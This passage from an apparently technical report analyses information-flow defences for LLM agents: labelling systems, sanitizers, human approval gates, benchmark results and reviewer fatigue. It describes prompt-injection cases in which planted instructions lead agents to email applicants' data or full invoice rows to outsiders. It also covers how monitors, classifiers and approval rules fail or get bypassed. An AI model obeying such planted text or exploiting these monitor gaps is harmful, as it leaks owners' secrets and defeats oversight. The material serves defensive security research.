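Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For a given sequence of tool calls, if two sets of stored data look the same to outsiders before the calls, they must also look the same afterwards. The property does not cover what outsiders learn from the agent's choice of sequence. An assistant that sends "Hello" only if the mailbox shows that a merger is going ahead satisfies explicit secrecy, because the word itself does not depend on the mailbox. Timing and message length are also outside the model.

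Costa and colleagues chose this property because noninterference would essentially forbid any call with effects visible to outsiders after a call that might read secrets.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. FIDES with checks completed 41% to 59% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the setting, while the unprotected agent completed 70% to 99%. The difference in completion rates was smaller with o1, a stronger model.

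The zero depends on correct labels. The team marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but engineers don't know in advance which fields attackers will use. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines a monitor that trusted a payee if the name had appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. One planted line defeated the check for 94–99% of the transfers it would otherwise have flagged. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) avoids this problem by labeling data by the channel it arrives on, never by its content.

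### Successors from 2026

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, gives the agent's whole conversation a label that each new document can only make more restrictive. Before each tool call, a monitor works out what the label would be after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in a single step. For example, one tool in their tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it out of the company. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow this.

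If a message breaks the rules, APPA does not simply stop the agent. It suggests registered ways to continue:

- An authority, which may be a rule, a person or another model, can approve the exact call once.
- A sanitizer can produce a version that is safe to send.
- If the data has no label yet, a trusted procedure can assign one within a fixed limit.

An approval leaves the conversation's label unchanged, so sending the same text again requires a new approval. As in Roscoe and Goldsmith's remedy, each approval releases only specific content.

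Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no call can break the release rules without such an approval, even if an attacker controls everything the model reads. They call this guarantee "authorized and audited release" and say it is not general noninterference. The proof assumes that tools behave as described and that the sanitizers work, and it excludes covert timing channels.

RANDORI, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, runs its planner, tools and retry loop inside one language that tracks labels. To avoid leaking data through retries, the agent first tests its program in a simulated world with no real data, and retries there until the program works. Its release points are "endorse" statements, which mark untrusted data as trusted.

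The noninterference theorem for this language allows for random choices. An observer who is not allowed to see the secrets must get each result with the same probability whatever the secrets are, apart from differences caused by runs that never finish. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 4% with another, the probability of any result can differ by at most 4 percentage points. Endorse statements do not weaken this protection, but the language has no matching statement for releasing secrets. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that the theorem would extend to such a statement, but would then protect only the trustworthiness of data and would not limit which secrets are released. For the email policy, the theorem could cover everything except Gate.

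Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task. The owner asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a text file, but the attacker has replaced the file. Labels can't distinguish the replacement from a genuine bill.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL agents that are secure individually can be insecure together. In their example, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, had it summarized, and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled it as data, but the third received the summary as part of its own instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

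The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels between agents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, separate CaMeL agents lost an average of 21.6 percentage points of usefulness, and multi-CaMeL lost another 3.2. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost less. All these tests ran without policy functions for data, so they measure whether an attacker can change the agents' plans but not whether secrets can leak within a permitted plan.

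The systems' results come from different benchmarks and models, so only the first three rows of this table are directly comparable:

| System | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy functions | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL with policy functions | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
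| RANDORI | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |
| FIDES with policy checks | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0 | 41–59% |
| APPA | AgentThreatBench, three models | 0 of 720 | 64–77% |
| APPA | Bench-Corp, three models | 0 of 600 | 87–91% |

The APPA models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios, two setups based on FIDES completed only 36–46% of the tasks and let 26–35% of the attacks through. But Kravchenko and colleagues configured these setups themselves. Their policies left out several of the benchmark's rules, such as exactly who may receive a document, so the gap may reflect the policies more than the design.

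Other successors try to reduce the loss of usefulness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) builds on FIDES with Prudentia, which gives the planner the policy. Prudentia completed more tasks with less human help than planners that had to follow the same policy without being given it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has the agent write code in a typed language, whose compiler rejects code that would send protected data to the wrong place. Only one AgentDojo attack counted as successful against it, because the agent quoted a planted hotel review to its user, which the policy permitted.

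### Checking that Gate is the only way out

Low attack success rates are weak evidence that information can leave an agent only through its trusted downgrader. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the tests could not show whether the protection worked for that model. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the agent's program would never use. Such attacks generally fail whether or not the agent tracks labels. AgentDojo also checks only whether the attacker reached a particular goal, so it would not detect a secret hidden in the timing of messages.

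A better test of the enforcement layer does not depend on the model behaving well. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Of 609 attacks, 18 got past the enforcement layer.

The intransitive purge also suggests testing the assistant with Gate switched off. If Gate never acts, what Outside observes must not depend on what Mailbox or Model does. The tester runs the assistant twice with different mailboxes and compares everything that leaves the machine, including web requests, logs and packet timing. Any difference caused by the mailbox reveals a path around Gate. The random choices must be the same in both runs, or the tester has to compare many runs statistically.

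This test misses leaks that travel with Gate's own messages, such as hidden text that the mail server attaches. To find those, the tester switches Gate on again, keeps everything Gate can observe the same, and changes only what it can't. What Outside observes should not change.

Tests cover only the runs that someone tries, so engineers also need to list every location that Model can write and Outside can read, as Rushby's theorem about access tables requires. For agents that write a program first, Nikolaou and colleagues check every path through the program before any tool runs. One of their rules forbids an agent from disconnecting a computer from the network until it has confirmed which computer is affected. A similar rule could forbid sending anything before Gate has approved it. The check covers only the program, so it would miss an image that the owner's screen fetches.

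Any method should apply to the version that people use. *PACE* (2026) defines a certified configuration, but all its experiments use a different one, which can send repaired calls without certifying them again.

### Where agents strain the theory

The standard definitions require a deterministic machine, but language models usually generate text partly at random. FIDES's guarantee assumes a deterministic model. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats the random choices as an input. Its interpreter is a deterministic function that looks up the model's answers in an imaginary table, and a theorem shows that filling the table at random gives the right probabilities. The domain Random plays the same role in the email policy.

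The definitions also assume a fixed set of domains, whereas agents start helpers and gain new tools while they run. The drawing has no arrows for a helper that does not exist yet. APPA gives each new helper the label of the agent that started it. If a helper started with a clean label, an agent could pass it a secret and have it send the secret.

The hardest problem is that a language model's context mixes all its inputs. Any word the model writes may depend on anything in its context, so a safe label for its output has to combine the labels of everything there. When Costa and colleagues made an ordinary agent obey their policies, its completion rate on the Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%. Labels can also get lost because many tools pass data through outside programs that don't track them.

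Treating Model as a single domain has the same effect in the theory. Once Gate sends a reply about a contract, IP-security allows Outside to learn about a medical report that Model read earlier. The designer can prevent this by giving each document its own reader and drawing an arrow to Gate only from the contract's reader. The purge then deletes the medical report even though Gate acts later.

This works only if the readers are separate and the medical report's reader passes nothing to a planner that can influence the reply. It also rules out tasks that need both documents, such as checking whether an illness affects a contract's deadline. For such tasks, the designer has to add an arrow, and Gate has to control what may go out.

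## Using a sanitizer or a human reviewer as the only way out

If nothing can reach Outside unless Gate sends it, the owner's secrets depend on what Gate does with each draft. Gate can send the draft unchanged, change it first, or hold it back. It fails if it releases something improper, but also if it holds back or mangles something harmless, because an owner who can't get ordinary mail out will soon switch Gate off.

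### Three kinds of sanitizer

The simplest sanitizer uses fixed formats. Gate sends only texts from an approved list, and Model can request one but can't write its own. Checking this takes a few lines of code. As with the 16 fixed replies, the number of choices limits what Model can signal. Blanks add choices. If "Your appointment is on ___ at ___" allows 30 dates and 16 times, Model can pick any of 480 combinations, which is almost 9 bits per message. Gate can prevent this by filling in the date and time from the calendar instead of letting Model choose them. The main weakness of fixed formats is that most real correspondence doesn't fit them.

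Pattern-based redaction lets Model write freely but searches each draft for strings of a known shape, such as a US Social Security number, and blanks them out. It can guarantee that no string of a listed shape leaves if Gate checks the text it sends, not just the text it received. For example, deleting Social Security numbers would turn "123-4123-45-67895-6789" into "123-45-6789", because the leftover pieces join up. Replacing each number with a marker avoids this. But the guarantee covers only listed shapes, so a number spelled out in words gets through.

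A language model can recognize a secret that has no fixed format, such as a sentence that implies an illness without naming it. It can mark passages for removal or rewrite the whole draft. It gives no guarantee, so the owner has to rely on error rates from tests.

| Sanitizer | What it can guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formats | Only approved texts leave | Most replies don't fit, and the choice of text still carries information |
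| Patterns | No string of a listed shape leaves | The same secret in another form gets through |
| Language model | Nothing | It misses implied facts, damages harmless text, and may obey instructions in the draft |

### How much sanitizers miss

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three tools for finding personal data. They filled templates with invented names, addresses and numbers to make 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, with typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The tools were spaCy, which learns to recognize names and places from examples; Presidio, a Microsoft tool that adds patterns to spaCy; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. On the messy texts they found these shares of the data:

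| Kind of data | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people | 95% | 95% | 78% |
| Locations | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Social Security numbers | – | 100% | 92% |
| IP addresses | – | 100% | 86% |
| Phone numbers | – | 76% | 100% |
| Credit card numbers | – | 70% | 54% |

Presidio's patterns found every Social Security number and IP address but missed 30% of the credit card numbers. Locations in the messy texts were hard for every tool to find, although Qwen had found 94% of them in the tidy texts. Qwen also gave unreadable output for 14 of the 560 messy texts. A gate has to hold such drafts because it can't check what they contain.

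The scoring counts a partly marked address as found, which is lenient because the rest of the address would still go out. It also counts a credit card number as missed if Qwen labeled it a Social Security number, which was a common mistake. That is harsh, because a gate that blanks out both kinds would still have removed the number.

Even a tool that finds most of the names may leave enough clues to identify someone. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with generated medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts about 100 invented people whose details followed US census data. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as a birth date or occupation. After a tool cleaned the text, a language model tried to identify the person. The attack succeeded if the model recovered the direct identifier, or enough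 of the indirect ones to narrow the US population to fewer than about five people.

| Tool | Identified, standard wording | Identified, unusual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial service) | 22% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% |
| Scrubadub (patterns and name recognition) | 37% | 89% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% |
| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% |

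Azure did best partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text. When the texts only implied the indirect identifiers, the tools barely helped, lowering the attack's success rate from 32% to 28%. Language also mattered in a smaller comparison, where the attack on Presidio's output succeeded for 48% of English texts but 88% of Spanish ones.

Krčo and colleagues also tested a method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a text while another tries to identify the person. When the rewriter had the exact list of details to hide, the attack succeeded for 2% of texts with standard wording. With Presidio's general list, it succeeded for 56%. An owner therefore has to describe precisely what the sanitizer should protect.

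An email can reveal more than personal details. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) used 514 real texts, including 342 emails from the energy company Enron and 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State. They broke the texts into 8,053 facts that a reader could infer, marked those that violated written security policies, and then had eleven language models redact the texts.

Blanking out keywords removed 36–52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model. Rewriting the text once removed 47–72%. GPT-5-mini removed the most, 80.9%, by rewriting each text twice, but it kept only 37.6% of the harmless facts, which makes the reply hardly worth sending.

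These rates are for single facts, so the rate for whole messages can be worse. If a message contains three sensitive facts and the sanitizer removes each with probability 0.809, independently of the others, it removes all three only 53% of the time.

Results across languages are no better. *REDACT* (2026) covers 51 kinds of personal data in 25 languages. The best model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 means finding everything and flagging nothing else. Rule-based tools did worst on the most sensitive data and on data that the text didn't state word for word.

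Newer models are better than the ones in these tests and may well miss fewer secrets. But in *RedacBench*, the methods that removed more secrets generally kept less of the non-secret content, so a higher removal rate alone doesn't make a sanitizer usable as a gate.

### Why a language model is a weak choice for Gate

A trusted domain must work correctly even when the domains that feed it are hostile. A language model that sanitizes drafts must read them, and an attacker may have written part of the text. A draft might include a note saying that the passage below is already public and must stay unchanged. Prompt injection could then work on Gate just as it worked on Model. If Gate also rewrites drafts, a successful injection can make it encode anything it has read in its new wording.

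The AI company Anthropic faced this problem in Claude Code, its coding agent, which can run commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, a second model decides whether risky commands may run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives only the user's requests and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages, which could sway the second model toward a bad decision, and the results of earlier commands, which may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material also made the second model worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request.

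An email gate can copy only part of this design. It can ignore Model's explanations, but it has to read the draft it is judging. It also needs the incoming email to judge a reply such as "Yes".

Even with this protection, the model makes mistakes. An early version let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

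OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections. They don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

A language model is safer in a smaller role, where it can hold back a draft but can't rewrite it or give final approval. If an attacker misleads the model, the draft still has to pass the pattern checks and the human reviewer.

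### What makes an approval valid

A person can understand what a message gives away, but her approval protects the owner only if it applies to what actually leaves. The theory suggests four conditions:

1. The reviewer sees exactly what Gate will send, including attachments, headers and hidden text.
2. Her approval covers that content and that recipient only.
3. Nothing changes between approval and sending.
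4. If several reviewers work separately, their queues don't reveal an order of events that the reviewers couldn't work out together.

TO-security requires a human reviewer to meet the first condition. The US Justice Department's January 2026 release of over three million pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein shows what can happen without it. According to the department's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress, more than 500 people did the first round of review, and 40 specialized attorneys then checked samples of their work.

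Within days, the department withdrew several thousand documents and media files because victims' lawyers had found names and other identifying details in the release. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026), in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*, report that readers could uncover some blacked-out text by double-clicking on it. Anyone who approved such a page by looking at the black bar had not seen the text underneath. A gate can prevent this by turning each page into a plain image and sending the same image that it showed the reviewer.

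The second and third conditions tie the approval to one exact message, much as Roscoe and Goldsmith put the released content into the release action. Gate can compute a digital fingerprint of the text, attachments and recipient when the reviewer approves, and compute it again just before sending. If the two differ, Gate returns the message to the reviewer. This check misses changes to a linked shared document, because someone can edit the document after approval without changing the link. Gate should attach a copy instead.

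The fourth condition prevents order leaks like the one in the public register. For example, a ticketing system that two reviewers share might number drafts as they arrive and print the number in the outgoing message. Gate can avoid this by assigning numbers only when messages leave. Even when no order leaks, separate reviewers can undo each other's work. In the Epstein release, a name might be blacked out in one copy of a document and visible in another.

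An approval can meet all four conditions and still be a mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name look right. To see the problem, the reviewer needs to know where the file's contents came from and what the user originally allowed.

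Hossain and colleagues tested how much this information helps. They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were improper. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact file, recipient and other details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
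| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The short description gave the worst results. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, and neither helped more than the other when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the improper requests, although they had far more reason to expect trouble than a reviewer of ordinary mail.

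### Why "always allow" adds an arrow

Many agents let users approve a whole class of actions in advance. Suppose Gate is a human reviewer, and she tells the mail program to always allow messages to a certain address (action r). Model later writes a message to that address (action m), and the program sends it at once.

| History | Intransitive purge for Outside | What Outside observes |
|---|---|---|
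| r | r | no message |
| r m | r | Model's message |

The purge deletes m because the reviewer takes no later action that could pass it on. IP-security therefore requires Outside to observe the same thing in both rows, but Outside receives a message only in the second. The system would be IP-secure only if the policy had an arrow Model → Outside.

The reviewer and the program that applies her rule need separate domains, as any component and its checker do, even if both are part of Gate. With separate domains, the drawing contains the path Model → Rule → Outside, which bypasses the reviewer.

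A narrower rule does less damage. If the reviewer allows one fixed sentence to one address, a filter function can limit the new arrow to that sentence, so Model controls only whether and when the sentence is sent. If she allows any text to that address, Model can send the entire mailbox there.

Standing approvals are common and broad. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Of all active users, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that amount to nearly the same thing, such as allowing anything that starts with "python". Such a rule approves any Python program, including ones not yet written that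 could delete files or send them anywhere. Trębacz and colleagues found the same Python rule among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI.

The 2026 paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

People may also click "always allow" without meaning it as a lasting policy. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 others, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a stable preference. OpenAI's documentation advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the agent's boundaries first, rather than train the reviewer to always approve them. For the email assistant, this means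 adding the new arrow to the policy explicitly and checking what it permits.

Careful rules don't automatically help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The agent attempted 7 actions nobody had requested, such as reading private messages. People who decided on each action separately blocked 60% of these. Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked only 40%.

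Only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions in the second group ran under an "allow" rule. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions it was asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

### How carefully people review

Most of the evidence on real reviewers comes from coding agents, where people approve commands instead of emails. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Many users also skip the prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

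Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test for carelessness, one has to plant a request that a careful reviewer would refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who were working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

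Testers also got worse with practice, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One would expect this drop from habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something that keeps appearing.

The testers had less at stake than people working on their own code, so real users may do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with auto mode. But many practitioners also say they don't read permission requests carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favorably, so the true figures may be worse.

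Reviewers also rely too much on work that looks finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. People readily found mistakes that made a visible test fail, but when all the visible tests passed, they often missed the mistake and were still highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others saw evidence of the mistake but misread it. An email reviewer might likewise trust a draft too much because a sanitizer has marked it as clean.

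A better display doesn't necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose Model drafts 10,000 messages, of which 20 are improper. A reviewer who catches 80% of the improper ones stops 16 and lets 4 out. If she also wrongly holds 2% of the 9,980 good messages, she delays about 200 of them. Someone then has to recheck about 216 held messages, of which only about 7% are improper.

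This reviewer approves 97.8% of all messages. Someone who held 216 messages at random, without reading any, would have the same approval rate but would catch less than one improper message on average. The owner can't use the approval rate to tell the two apart.

Fatigue changes the result quickly:

| Share of improper messages caught | Improper messages let out |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 50% | 10 |
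| 17%, like Anthropic's testers early in a session | about 17 |
| 5%, like the same testers after 50 prompts | 19 |

A reviewer's catch rate may also fall during the job. Suppose she catches 80% of improper messages in the first 2,000 messages and 40% in the remaining 8,000, and the 20 improper ones are spread evenly. On average, she lets out 0.8 of the first 4 and 9.6 of the other 16, or about 10 total. Five people who each reviewed 2,000 messages and stayed at 80% would together let out 4 on average.

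Careful review of 10,000 messages would take 92 hours at 33 seconds per decision, the median for the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested. Split among the five reviewers, the work would still take each of them more than two working days, so they would need breaks to stay at 80%.

### Putting a sanitizer before the reviewer

The sanitizer has to come before the reviewer. If it changed messages after approval, the reviewer would not have seen what Gate sends. The policy is therefore Model → Sanitizer → Reviewer → Outside.

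Suppose the sanitizer stops 12 of the 20 improper messages. The expected number that still get out is

20 × P(sanitizer misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the sanitizer missed).

If the sanitizer misses 8 of 20 bad messages and the reviewer catches 80% of those 8, an average of 20 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6 get through, compared with 4 without the sanitizer. But the reviewer may miss much more than her usual 20%, because messages that a program misses can be hard for people to catch too.

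Perhaps 12 of the 20 contain something obvious, such as a card number, and the other 8 only hint at a secret. Without a sanitizer, the reviewer catches all 12 obvious ones and 4 subtle ones, 16 in total. A sanitizer that stops only the obvious ones leaves her the 8 subtle ones, and she still lets 4 out. If she also relaxes because the sanitizer has already checked everything, she may catch only 2 of the 8 and let 6 out, which is worse than having no sanitizer.

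| How the reviewer handles the 8 messages the sanitizer missed | Improper messages let out |
|---|---|
| She catches 80%, as usual | 1.6 |
| She catches half, because they are the hard ones | 4 |
| She catches a quarter, because she also trusts the sanitizer | 6 |

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier and the testers missed the same dangerous commands more often than chance would predict. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. They refused only 6, so adding them to the classifier would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110.

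A sanitizer helps most when it catches what people overlook. Pattern matching finds every correctly formatted Social Security number, even on page 40 of an attachment, where a tired reviewer may not look. But the reviewer may notice that a polite refusal hints at a merger. Sanitizers can also catch what other sanitizers miss, so Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend combining tools such as Presidio and Qwen. Presidio found every Social Security number but missed a quarter of the phone numbers, while Qwen found every phone number but missed some Social Security numbers.

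The owner also has to decide how cautious the sanitizer should be. Anthropic's early classifier worked in two stages, with the second rechecking whatever the first flagged. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Both stages together missed 17% and wrongly flagged 0.4%. If the same rates applied to the 10,000 messages, the first stage alone would let out about 1 improper message and hold about 850 good ones, while both stages together would let out 3 or 4 and hold about 40.

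A sanitizer can also save the reviewer work by sending clearly harmless messages itself and referring only the doubtful ones to her. Suppose it refers 1,000 of 10,000 messages, including 18 of the 20 improper ones. The other two improper messages leave without review. If the reviewer catches 80% of the 18, an average of 3.6 more get out, for a total of 5.6. She also wrongly holds only about 20 good messages, compared with about 200 if she read all 10,000. If she read them all and still caught 80%, only 4 improper messages would get out, but if reading so many lowered her catch rate below 72%, more than 5.6 would.

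This arrangement adds an arrow from Sanitizer to Outside, so the sanitizer has to be trustworthy by itself for whatever it sends. Fixed formats suit this role better than a language model does.

Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division of labor. They built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks violations automatically. In tests with two small language models as agents, it reduced the number of successful attacks out of 120 from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. But when part of the record was missing, blocking every unclear case lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks to 77%. They propose sending unclear cases to a person, with a note of what information is missing.

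To choose among these arrangements, the owner needs to know how often the sanitizer and the reviewer each fail, and how often they fail on the same messages. Gate can measure this by occasionally adding a fake improper draft that it will never send. With 50 such drafts, a true catch rate of 80% would usually be measured as between 69% and 91%. Measuring the overlap takes more drafts, because only the drafts that the sanitizer misses show what the reviewer adds.
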